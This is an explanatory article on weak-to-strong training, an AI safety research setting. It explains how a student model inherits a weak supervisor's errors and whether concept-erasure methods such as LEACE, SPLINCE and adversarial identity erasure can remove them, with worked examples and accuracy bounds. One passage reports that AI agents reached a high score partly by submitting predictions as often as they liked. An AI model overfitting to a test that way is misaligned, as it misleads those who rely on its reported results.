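# Choosing which concept to erase when debiasing a student model against a weak supervisor

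## How does a student pick up its supervisor's mistakes, and what would erasure change?

Most machine-learning models learn from labels, which are answers supplied by a person or another model. Training adjusts the new model until it gives the same answers. In weak-to-strong training, the labels come from a weak supervisor, a person or model that is less capable than the student learning from them. AI safety researchers study this arrangement because people may have to train systems whose work they cannot reliably check. The labels will then contain mistakes that nobody catches, and a student that learns everything in the labels will learn those mistakes too.

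Debiasing means keeping the knowledge in the supervisor's labels and discarding the mistakes. One way to attempt this is concept erasure, which edits the student's internal activations to remove a chosen piece of information so the student can't use it. With a weak supervisor, that could be the supervisor's identity, its answers, its internal computations, or where it tends to err.

### From weak labels to a trained student

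*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the OpenAI procedure that later work builds on. The team fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on gold labels, which are correct answers from a trusted source. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.) The small model then answered a new batch of items, and its answers, both right and wrong, became the weak labels. The team trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on that batch using only the weak labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on gold labels, and its score represents what the student could do under perfect supervision.

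The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (gold-trained student's score − supervisor's score)

Say the supervisor scores 70%, the gold-trained student 90% and the weakly trained student 80%. The weakly trained student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between the other two, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

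Burns and colleagues ran this experiment with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language benchmarks, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, even though the training objective doesn't reward this. The largest students often had a PGR above 0.5 on the language benchmarks, but on reward modelling it was usually around 0.1.

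Those numbers are from 2023. More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one, and reached a PGR of only 0.23. A team of AI agents reached 0.97 on the same task in five days, though they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which makes overfitting to the test easier. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. So the gap can close on a small testbed, but these results don't show that it has closed in general.

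### Signs that students copy errors

A student that fitted its labels perfectly would give the supervisor's answer to every question and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues expected this from plain training with unlimited data. Real training falls well short of perfect copying, so they measured how much students copy in practice.

Burns and colleagues' plainest evidence that students copy their supervisors' mistakes is how often the two agree. A student agrees with its supervisor when both are right or when both make the same mistake, and both cannot be right more often than the supervisor is. If a supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student has reproduced the supervisor's error on at least 10% of all items. They found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in many cases, across all three kinds of task and all model sizes.

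Accuracy over the course of training also suggests that students learn their supervisor's mistakes. When the student was only slightly larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on gold labels typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen every training item once. The student was getting better at predicting the supervisor while getting worse at the task, which differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises items it has seen repeatedly. Stopping training when gold-label accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language benchmarks, but this isn't a legitimate method because it requires gold labels.

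Their third finding suggests that students do not simply imitate the supervisor. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit those errors and the same instruction to do so. The trend was strongest on the items the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

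That reassuring finding may not hold for future models. The same paper warns that its students may have lacked good internal features for imitating a small language model. A future model trained on an enormous amount of human writing will probably represent human judgement very well, including its errors, which would make a human supervisor easy to copy. The case for erasure is strongest then, because the information that makes copying possible is already in the student before the supervisor starts training it.

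### Which mistakes get through

Work since 2023 has mostly converged on one answer: a student inherits the errors that its own representation makes easy to express. (The representation is the vector of internal activations from which the student computes its answer.)

In an example from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), the supervisor uses two rules to label film reviews, positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A student that sees only which words occur can put all its weight on those two words, reproduce the rules exactly and learn nothing more. A student that reads a pretrained sentence embedding, in which reviews of similar meaning lie close together, does better than the rules. Many of a mislabelled review's neighbours have correct labels, so the student cannot fit the mistake without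 getting those neighbours wrong.

An inequality that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) takes over from earlier theory puts the same idea in terms of error:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is the distance between the student's predictions and the weak labels after training, and ε is a residual that goes to zero in the ideal case. The student's gain comes from the part of the weak labels it fails to fit. This is useful as a bound, but it doesn't identify which part of the supervisor's error the student fails to fit.

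Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show exactly how a student picks up its supervisor's mistakes when the student is linear in its labels, such as a linear classifier trained with squared loss on frozen activations. In the simplest version, the student inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and adds whatever error it would have made if trained on gold labels. A supervisor's raw accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. In one of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two worlds, but the student's squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the large error lies outside what the student can represent.

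They also show that unlabelled data cannot reveal which case applies, because adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves the weak labels unchanged. The theory does not cover fine-tuning a whole network, which changes the representation, so it supports the general picture better than it predicts how any particular language model will behave.

The number of weak labels also matters. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student and supervisor of equal capacity, both linear and both trained to convergence. The student outperforms the supervisor only when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it gets too little signal, and with too many it can learn the supervisor's noise. The paper points to large-scale experiments on language models in which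 more labels from the teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage. This fits the falling accuracy curves from 2023, although in the theory the cause is the amount of data, not the length of training.

Some of a supervisor's errors have a recognisable cause. For example, a supervisor that learned about cows mostly from pictures of pastures may mistake the pasture for the cow. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors whose training data contained few examples from a minority group, such as cows in deserts. If the minority group is equally rare in that data and in the data the supervisor labels for the student, the student outperforms the supervisor, given enough weak labels. If the two shares differ, the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the difference, and it can disappear however many labels there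 are. Errors from a spurious cue like the pasture are natural targets for erasure because we can say what they depend on, which we can't do for most of a weak model's errors.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks and sorted the test items by which models answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and a copy of the student trained on gold labels was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. On yes/no tasks, the other 28.1% are errors copied from the supervisor or indistinguishable from copied ones. Where the supervisor was right and the gold-trained copy was wrong, the weakly trained student was still right 42.2% of the time. It had learned something from the supervisor that gold labels alone did not bring out, which matters when deciding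 what to erase.

Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The supervisor's answers therefore contain knowledge as well as errors, and an erasure that doesn't separate the two will remove both.

### Three forms of erasure

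Burns and colleagues related the problem to debiasing, but noted that the standard methods work on known biases, such as poor performance on a particular minority group. The errors a weak supervisor makes through lack of ability are an unknown bias. Every erasure method needs a target concept, a variable z whose value the user can supply for a set of items, and removes information about z from the representation x. Methods differ in how they find that information and in how much of it they are guaranteed to remove.

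One form of erasure uses an adversary, a second model trained to predict z from the representation, while training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a well-known linear version, RLACE, as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a projection of limited rank chosen to prevent this. In other versions, the adversary is a neural network and the student's own weights are trained to hide the concept. This approach is flexible and can continue for as long as the student trains. However, a better adversary might still predict z after this one fails.

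Instead of training an adversary, one can add a penalty to the loss that grows with whatever statistical dependence between x and z the chosen measure can detect. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) uses a kernel measure of dependence. Roughly, this measure takes a large family of functions of x and another of functions of z, and adds up the squared covariances between them. In a sample, the total is high when items that are close together in the representation also tend to share the same value of z. With rich enough families, the total is zero only when x and z are fully independent, so that no classifier can predict z from x. In practice, training estimates the measure from a finite sample and trades it off against the task, so full independence isn't guaranteed.

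The remaining form of erasure is a linear projection. It changes x so that no linear classifier can predict z from x better than a constant guess would. This is a weaker goal than the other forms have, but the projection achieves it exactly. The projection is computed with a formula, so it needs no training.

### The LEACE formula

The formula comes from Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure. They proved that several conditions amount to the same thing. No linear classifier beats a constant guess at z, under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is identical for every value of z. And that holds if and only if every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z:

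Cov(x, z) = 0

Many linear edits achieve this. Setting the whole representation to zero is one of them. LEACE is the edit that achieves it with the smallest average squared change to x:

r(x) = x − M⁻¹ P M (x − μ)

Here x is the representation of one item, r(x) is the edited version, and μ is the average representation over all items. M is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of x. Multiplying by M gives every direction variance 1 and removes the correlations between directions. P is the orthogonal projection, in that whitened space, onto the directions that covary with z. For a yes/no concept there is at most one such direction. M⁻¹ undoes the whitening. If some coordinates are redundant, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. Read from right to left, the formula centres the item, whitens it, keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, converts that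 part back into the original units and subtracts it from x.

For a yes/no concept, erasure amounts to finding the best linear predictor of z from x, then subtracting from each coordinate of x the part that this predictor accounts for.

Suppose half of a set of essays are long (z = +1) and half are short (z = −1). The representation contains z and a quality score q, which has mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with z. Deleting z from the representation would not be enough, because a linear classifier could still use q to guess length. LEACE sets the z coordinate to zero and replaces q with q − 0.5z, which has no covariance with length. The average squared change to the representation is 1.25. A perpendicular projection that removes the same covariance would change it by 1.4, because it ignores the correlation between the two coordinates. Erasing length with LEACE also removes some of the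 information about quality in q.

Fitting the eraser requires values of z for a sample of items, but applying it requires only x, so a concept that takes a lot of work to label needs labels only for that sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds exactly on the fitting sample but only approximately on new items. Linear erasure is also much weaker than full independence. If a coordinate is 0 whenever z is "no", and −2 or +2 with equal chance whenever z is "yes", its average is 0 in both groups and LEACE leaves it unchanged, but squaring it reveals z.

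He and colleagues also used LEACE on image embeddings from four vision models, over 85 pairs of facial attributes, with one attribute as the task and the other as the concept to erase. In all four models, the erased attribute was still detectable among images with the same task label. This matters for a student trained on weak labels because, among items with the same gold label, the weak label varies only when the supervisor errs.

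### Four candidates for the target concept

Given weak labels, z could be any of four things. It could be the supervisor's identity, meaning which of several people or models labelled the item, or the weak label, meaning the answer the supervisor gave. It could be the supervisor's internal activations, which are a vector rather than a single yes or no and are available only when the supervisor is a model whose internals are accessible. Or it could be a learned prediction of supervisor error, from a classifier that estimates from the item whether the supervisor will get it wrong.

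Some methods related to the last idea don't erase anything. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns when to trust the weak supervisor and filters the weak labels accordingly before the student trains on them. No published experiment appears to compare the four as erasure targets in weak-to-strong training, so part of the argument has to rest on a small worked example.

Take 1,000 yes/no items, of which 500 are truly yes. The supervisor is right on 800 and makes 100 mistakes of each kind:

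| | Supervisor answers yes | Supervisor answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Truly yes | 400 | 100 |
| Truly no | 100 | 400 |

The gold label y and the supervisor's weak label w are each +1 for yes and −1 for no. The supervisor error e is "yes" on the 200 items where w and y differ, and "no" on the rest. The signed error, w − y, also records the direction of the error. It is +2 on the 100 false yeses, −2 on the 100 false noes and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the student's representation holds exactly two numbers, y and w.

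If this student is trained on the weak labels, using y would conflict with 200 of its 1,000 labels, while using w would match them all. The student therefore learns to use w and scores 80%. A gold-trained student would use y and score 100%, so PGR is (80 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0. This is a worst case, since no real representation encodes the supervisor's answer so cleanly, and students in experiments usually do better than their supervisors. But it isolates the failure that erasure is meant to prevent, in which the student has the right answer available in y but training leads it to use w.

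Suppose next that we erase w completely and leave y untouched. The training labels still contain the same 200 mistakes, but the student can no longer tell which items the supervisor got wrong. Its best strategy is to answer yes when y is +1 and no when y is −1, which matches the training label four times out of five. The student now misses 200 training labels where it missed none before, but it scores 100% on the gold labels.

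A good target concept should produce that result, but the example shows why this is difficult. The supervisor is usually right, so y and w agree on 800 items and disagree on 200, which gives them a correlation of (800 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.6. A linear eraser aimed at w has to remove everything that covaries with w, including y.

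## What decides how much correct knowledge an erasure destroys?

Erasing a concept also destroys some correct knowledge whenever the concept is correlated with the right answer, as the weak label is with the gold label in the example above. The amount lost depends mainly on how well the concept predicts the right answer and how thoroughly the eraser has to hide the concept. The choice of erasure algorithm matters less, and in one common setup it makes no difference.

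### The limit under full independence

Suppose a model checks 1,000 X-rays for fractures. Hospital A took 700 of them, and 40% of those show a fracture. Hospital B took the other 300, and 10% of those do. We want to erase information about the hospital so completely that the model's answers don't help anyone guess where a scan came from.

A perfect model fails this test. It reports a fracture on 280 scans from hospital A and 30 from hospital B, so a reported fracture makes hospital A much more likely. To avoid revealing the hospital, the model has to report fractures at the same rate for both. If that rate is 40%, it can get every scan from hospital A right, but it has to report 120 fractures at hospital B, where there are only 30, which makes 90 mistakes. If the rate is 10%, it has to miss 210 fractures at hospital A. A rate of 25% causes 105 mistakes at A and 45 at B, or 150 in total. The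 best possible result is 90 mistakes, or 91% accuracy, even with a bigger model or more training data.

The same argument works for any yes/no truth y and any yes/no concept z. Let p₁ be the share of items with a true answer of yes among those where z is yes, and p₀ the same share where z is no. Let m be the share of items with the rarer value of z. If the model's answer is independent of z, then

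accuracy ≤ 1 − m × |p₁ − p₀|

The proof takes a few lines. Independence means the model says yes at a single rate, q, in both groups. In a group where the true rate is p, it must get at least |p − q| of the items wrong, because each wrong answer moves the number of yeses by only one. The overall error is the average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by group size, and both weights are at least m. So

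error ≥ m × |p₁ − q| + m × |p₀ − q| ≥ m × |p₁ − p₀|

The last step holds because going from p₁ to p₀ through q is never shorter than going directly. For the X-rays, the formula gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, as before.

If the concept has nothing to do with the truth, the difference in rates is zero and requiring independence doesn't lower the best possible accuracy. If the concept is the truth, and yes and no are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip. Erasing a rare concept can force only a small loss, at most 2 percentage points for a concept that holds for 2% of items. But the loss can be very uneven. All 90 of the best model's mistakes are at hospital B, where it gets 30% of the scans wrong.

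This formula is a weighted version of a theorem in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019). The theorem is about fairness, where z is a group such as gender, and it adds the two groups' error rates instead of averaging them by size. Under independence, that sum is at least |p₁ − p₀|, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half that difference. The sum gives both groups equal weight, which exposes harm to a small group that overall accuracy would hide. We usually measure a weakly trained student's overall accuracy, so the formula here includes m.

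Their theorem also covers incomplete erasure. If the model still predicts yes more often in one group than in the other, the minimum for the sum falls by the size of that gap. In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) show that a randomised classifier can reach the limit exactly if it starts from the best possible unconstrained predictor. They also found that the limit has no simple formula for a concept with more than two values, such as which of several annotators labelled an item, but a linear program can compute it.

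Zhao and Gordon tested how close a real eraser comes to this limit, using 1994 US census data. The task was to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, and the concept to erase was gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, and women made up 32.7% of the sample. The formula therefore gives a minimum error of 0.327 × 0.197, or about 6.4%. Zhao and Gordon trained a small neural network along with an adversary that tried to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the adversary's weight.

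| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Gap between men and women in predicted high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Most of the gap disappeared with less than one extra point of error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added another 3.5 points of error and barely changed the gap. This result comes from one dataset and one network, but it shows that the limit is only a minimum. The network's error was already well above it before any erasure, and weighting the adversary too heavily added error that independence didn't require.

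### An eraser can destroy more than it has to

The accuracy limit covers a single question, but a representation holds information about many. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit on the total information that can survive erasure. A representation that is fully independent of the concept z can keep at most H(x | z) of information about the original x, which is the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known. For a yes/no concept that splits the data evenly and that x fully determines, this is one bit less than x contained. The result assumes a finite set of possible representations, none of which occurs under two different values of the concept, and the limit isn't reachable for every dataset. Beyond the limit, each extra bit the eraser keeps about x leaks at least one bit about the concept.

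An erasure's effect on the student depends on which information is lost as well as how much. The limit of one bit, which seems small for a representation made of thousands of numbers, restricts only the amount.

If there are eight equally common representations, four where z is yes and four where z is no, telling them apart takes 3 bits. An eraser can pair each "yes" representation with a "no" one and give both the same output. That leaves four possible outputs, or 2 bits, and z is equally likely to be yes or no for each of them. The erasure is therefore perfect, and it keeps as much information as the limit allows.

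Now suppose the correct answer is yes for two of the four representations in each group. The concept and the correct answer are then unrelated, so the accuracy limit is 100%. If the eraser pairs representations that have the same correct answer, the student can still get everything right. If it pairs representations with opposite answers, every output is equally likely to mean yes or no, and the student can only guess. Both erasers remove exactly one bit, so an objective based only on independence and maximum information doesn't distinguish between them.

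Real erasers rarely fail this badly. In a controlled test, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used data with known underlying coordinates and made one of them increasingly dependent on the concept. The concept was undetectable after erasure at every level of dependence. Two coordinates unrelated to the concept remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the dependent one became gradually harder to recover as its dependence grew. This is how we want an eraser to behave, but the test was designed to keep the unrelated knowledge in separate coordinates.

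*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, an eraser that tries to make the representations of each group follow the same distribution and lets users choose how many dimensions to keep. One of its tests uses Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid gender well but made the representations much less useful. LEOPARD could balance the two goals better in several settings. But past a certain point, removing more dimensions hid gender only slightly better and seriously damaged the rest of the information. This resembles the census experiment, where the last bit of erasure also did the most damage.

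A strong student may lose less correct knowledge than a weak one. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* introduces a method that erases a concept gradually, showing how much useful information is lost at each stage. The loss was smaller for representations from more capable models, which keep different concepts more separate. A strong student would still be subject to the accuracy limit, because that depends on how often the truth and the concept go together in the data, which a better representation doesn't change.

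### Linear erasure costs less because it removes less

Linear erasure removes only the covariance with the concept, so the accuracy limit doesn't apply to it. The X-rays show why. Suppose the representation of each scan is two numbers: y, which is 1 for a fracture and 0 otherwise, and another number for the hospital. LEACE turns the hospital number into a constant. It also shifts y so that its average is the same at both hospitals, 0.31, which is the share of fractures over all 1,000 scans. The shifted values of y are:

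| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| No fracture | −0.09 | 0.21 |

A linear head (a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the representation) trained on gold labels with squared loss can now classify anything above 0.5 as a fracture. It gets every scan right, which is 9 points better than the best possible result under full independence.

It can do this because the values still contain information about the hospital. Each of the four values occurs at only one hospital, so a small non-linear layer could identify the hospital perfectly. Even a single cutoff reveals something, since every scan with a value above 1 comes from hospital B. LEACE's guarantee covers linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, such as squared or logistic loss, but not a cutoff set by hand.

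However, linear erasure narrows the gap between fractures and healthy scans. They were 1 apart before the erasure. Afterwards, the lowest fracture value is 0.91 and the highest healthy value is 0.21, so the gap is only 0.7. In this kind of example, the gap after erasure is always 1 − |p₁ − p₀|. A narrower gap makes no difference when the values are exact, but real activations are noisy, so it leads to more mistakes. As the concept gets closer to being the truth itself, the gap shrinks to zero and the erasure removes the right answer too.

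Whether linear erasure is enough for a weakly trained student depends on which parts of the student are still being trained. A linear head trained alone on frozen activations can't rebuild the concept. But trainable layers after the erasure can learn something like the cutoff above, and the student may then go back to copying the supervisor. Linear erasure therefore preserves more correct knowledge than full independence does, but leaves more of the concept for the student to recover.

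### Different erasers, same predictions

LEACE changes the representation less than any other linear eraser, but this often doesn't protect other knowledge any better. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, that if two linear erasers remove the same directions and we then refit a linear head without regularisation after each, the two heads make identical predictions.

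For a yes/no concept, a linear eraser only has to remove one direction, meaning send it to zero. That direction is the line between the two groups' average representations. LEACE and ordinary perpendicular projection both remove it, and differ only in how they change the rest of the representation.

To see why the theorem holds, write the eraser as a matrix P and the head's weights as b. (Any constant shift can go into the head's intercept.) The head's score for an item is

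score = b · (P x) = v · x, where v = Pᵀ b

As b runs over all possible weights, v runs over every vector perpendicular to the removed directions, so the set of available scoring rules depends only on which directions P removes. Fitting without regularisation picks the rule in this set with the lowest training loss, so the same set and training data give the same rule.

The earlier example represents each essay by two numbers, its length z and a quality score q that has covariance 0.5 with z. LEACE turns each essay into (0, q − 0.5z), and a perpendicular projection turns it into (−0.4, 0.8) × (q − 0.5z). Both leave only q − 0.5z for a head to use, and a refitted head can multiply it by whatever number it needs.

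The constraint on v means that the average score must be the same in both groups, or equivalently that the score must have zero covariance with z. The damage from linear erasure with a refitted head is therefore the difference in performance between the best linear rule and the best linear rule whose score is uncorrelated with the concept. Reducing that damage requires choosing a different concept, because a more refined eraser for the same concept gives the same result. Full independence is a much stronger requirement, under which the answer can carry no information about the concept.

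The proof doesn't depend on what labels the head is fitted to, so it also applies to a student trained on weak labels. If two erasers remove the same directions, the students trained with them will copy the same mistakes.

The theorem doesn't cover erasers that remove extra directions. Some older methods repeatedly train a classifier to find the concept and project out the direction it used, which can remove more than necessary. Removing each extra direction leaves fewer scoring rules available to the head, so its fit to the training labels can only stay the same or get worse.

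There are two other exceptions. One is regularisation, which penalises large weights. If an eraser has shrunk a useful part of the representation, the head needs larger weights to use it, which increases the penalty, so the choice of eraser affects the result. The other is when nobody refits the head, for instance when someone edits the activations of a finished language model but keeps its original output layer. That layer can't compensate for any shrinking or shifting.

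In weak-to-strong training, the student always learns during or after the erasure, so the frozen head isn't the usual case. But practitioners often use weight decay or stop training early, and both regularise the student. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning the whole network. The result is most reliable for the simplest student, a linear head trained to convergence on frozen activations.

### Protecting the task during erasure

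Holstege and colleagues designed an eraser for the cases where the choice does matter. They called it SPLICE in the June 2025 preprint, and Holstege and colleagues renamed it SPLINCE in the version for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. It adds a second condition to the one that LEACE satisfies:

P Cov(x, z) = 0

P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The first line removes the covariance with the concept. The second keeps each coordinate's covariance with a task label y unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out that keeping only the total amount of covariance would generally be a weaker requirement. Among all linear maps that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the representation least.

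Suppose the task in the essay example is to predict quality. The two numbers in the original representation, z and q, have covariances of 0.5 and 1 with quality. LEACE reduces these to 0 and 0.75. SPLINCE restores them to 0.5 and 1 by representing each essay as (0.67, 1.33) × (q − 0.5z). This recovers no lost knowledge, because both new numbers are multiples of q − 0.5z and SPLINCE only rescales it. The rescaling helps a frozen head, whose scores keep the same covariance with the task as before the edit. It also helps a regularised head, which can now use smaller weights. It makes no difference to an unregularised head that we refit.

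This only works if Cov(x, z) for the concept and Cov(x, y) for the task lie along different lines. If they lie along the same line, no map can meet both conditions, because it would have to remove a direction and also leave it unchanged. Holstege and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. When the two are nearly aligned, the stretching becomes extreme. In the essay example, the quality coordinate is multiplied by 1 / (1 − c²), where c is the correlation between length and quality. This multiplier is 1.33 when c is 0.5 but about 5.3 when c is 0.9. In a real representation, any noise in that direction would grow by the same factor.

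Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier erasers on Bias in Bios and on Winobias, another test of gender bias, and that it removed the protected attribute with minimal damage to the main task. Their theorem shows that an unregularised head would make the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE, because both methods remove the same direction. SPLINCE can therefore be more accurate than LEACE only when the head is regularised or frozen.

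For a weakly supervised student, there is a further problem: SPLINCE needs the task label, and we may only have the supervisor's version of it. The weak label w is the gold label plus the signed error, so its covariance with the representation has two parts:

Cov(x, w) = Cov(x, y) + Cov(x, w − y)

If we use w as the task label, SPLINCE protects both parts, including the direction that helps the student predict the supervisor's mistakes.

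This would be harmless if the mistakes were random. Suppose the supervisor gave the wrong answer on a random 20% of items. With labels of +1 and −1, Cov(x, w) would be 0.6 × Cov(x, y), which points in the same direction as the covariance with the true label, so protecting one would protect the other. But a student can't learn to predict random mistakes from the item, so there would be little reason to erase anything. Erasure is worth attempting when the mistakes are systematic, and then the weak label gives SPLINCE the wrong direction to protect.

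The outcome also depends on which concept we erase. If it is the weak label, which is also the stand-in for the task, the two conditions contradict each other. If it is the signed error, both conditions can hold, but they force the edited representation to have the same covariance with the truth that the original had with the weak label. The weak label's mistakes then distort the covariance that SPLINCE was supposed to preserve. A sample of gold labels avoids this, and it can be much smaller than the training set because SPLINCE only uses it to estimate Cov(x, y). But with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred gold labels, that estimate will be noisy, and SPLINCE will protect a direction that is only roughly right.

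## What does erasing the supervisor's identity achieve?

Erasing the supervisor's identity requires labels from at least two supervisors and a record of who labelled each item, but no gold labels. With a single supervisor, as in the standard weak-to-strong experiment, identity is the same for every item, so there is nothing to erase. The record also shows where supervisors disagree, which is one sign of error, but an identity eraser doesn't use that information.

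We erase the supervisor's identity so that the student can't tell who labelled an item, and we hope this stops it from copying that supervisor's habits. Whether this works depends mostly on how we divide the items between the supervisors.

### Random assignment and specialists

Suppose two supervisors label product reviews as positive or negative, and we assign each review to one of them at random. Nothing in a review then predicts who will label it. The student computes its representation from the review alone, so the representation can't predict the supervisor either, and erasing the supervisor's identity changes nothing.

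LEACE can even do slight damage here. In any finite sample, chance produces a small covariance between the representation and the supervisor's identity. LEACE removes a whole direction to eliminate that covariance, however small it is. Losing one arbitrary direction out of thousands probably does little harm, but it has no benefit.

Suppose the supervisors specialise. Supervisor A labels 500 book reviews, of which 70% are truly positive, and supervisor B labels 500 phone reviews, of which 30% are. The student can easily tell books from phones, and therefore who labelled each review. If we fully erase the supervisor's identity, the student has to call the same share of book and phone reviews positive, and the accuracy limit from the previous section is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80%. This limit would apply even if both supervisors were perfect. Linear erasure would do less damage, as it did with the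 X-rays.

Identity erasure can still help when the supervisors are specialists. Suppose half of each product's reviews are positive. A is always right, while B recognises every positive review but calls 150 of the 250 negative phone reviews positive. The student's representation holds two numbers, the true sentiment and the product. A student that fits the labels as well as possible will call every phone review positive, because B calls even most of the negative ones positive. It gets 250 of the 1,000 reviews wrong and scores 75%.

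If we erase the product, the student sees 500 negative reviews, of which 350 have the correct label. It learns to call them negative and scores 100%. This works because B's mistakes are now pooled with A's correct labels. Randomly assigning reviews to A and B would have given the same result without an eraser, as long as B made this mistake equally often on books. So where we control who labels what, random assignment is simpler.

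Neither approach removes a mistake that both supervisors make. If A also labeled 150 of its 250 negative reviews positive, 300 of the 500 negative reviews would have the wrong label. The student would label every review positive and score 50%, with or without the erasure.

### Hiding the worker from a name tagger

The closest experiment comes from crowd annotation, where many non-experts label the same dataset. *Adversarial Learning for Chinese NER from Crowd Annotations* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studies named-entity recognition (NER), the task of marking names in text, such as those of people, songs or brands.

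Their system reads each sentence with two neural networks, called the common network and the private network. Both are bidirectional LSTMs, which process a sequence in both directions. A tagger then combines their outputs to mark the names. An adversary is trained to predict which worker labelled the sentence. Training reverses the adversary's gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight, before passing it back to the common network.

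The adversary sees the worker's labels as well as the common network's output. Yang and colleagues explain that the sentence alone isn't enough to identify the worker. In their largest dataset, three workers labelled each sentence, so no one could tell from the sentence which of them produced a given set of labels. This is close to random assignment, where there would be little to erase if the adversary saw only the sentence.

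But showing the labels to the adversary changes what the common network has to remove. Suppose one worker is always right and another makes random mistakes on 40% of items. If the common network represents the right answer, the adversary can compare it with the label, and any mismatch identifies the second worker. To hide the worker's identity completely, the common network would have to remove the right answer too. In practice, the tagging objective rewards keeping the right answer, so training settles on a compromise.

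Yang and colleagues hired 43 students to label 16,948 sentences from a chatbot. Five students labelled about 2,300 product titles and 2,300 shopping queries, with two students labelling each one. Experts then labelled the test sentences, 700 from the chatbot and 300 from each of the shopping datasets. The scores are F1, which combines the share of names the system marks that are correct with the share of real names it finds.

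| System | Chatbot | Product titles | Shopping queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on all labels | 84.91 | 73.91 | 69.15 |
| One network, trained on majority votes | 81.57 | not tested | not tested |
| One network, with a vector for each worker during training | 84.89 | 74.49 | 69.26 |
| Common and private networks, with the adversary | 85.99 | 75.15 | 71.53 |

The adversarial system beat the plain network by 1.1, 1.2 and 2.4 points. These gains are small but statistically significant. The gold labels make them relevant to a weakly trained student, which also has to do better than the labels it was trained on.

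They are weaker evidence for erasure, though. The private network also feeds the tagger, and nothing makes it independent of the worker. Information that training removes from the common network may therefore still reach the tagger through the private one, including information that lets the tagger copy a worker's habits. So the experiment tests whether adding worker-independent features helps, not whether removing identity from the whole student does. The plain network also lacks the adversary and the second LSTM, so some of the gain could come from the extra capacity.

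Yang and colleagues also describe a training sentence that all three workers labelled wrongly but the adversarial system labelled correctly. The user had said the chatbot's name, Xiaobai, twice in a row, and the system marked the two names separately. This one sentence doesn't show that the system can correct a mistake all the workers make systematically, because it could have learned the right answer from other sentences.

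### Keyword rules as supervisors

Identity erasure has more information to remove when each supervisor is a simple rule. *KnowMAN* (März, Asgari and colleagues, 2021) uses rules that label any text containing a certain keyword or pattern, so the rule can be identified from the keyword in the student's input. An adversary predicts the rule from the student's representation.

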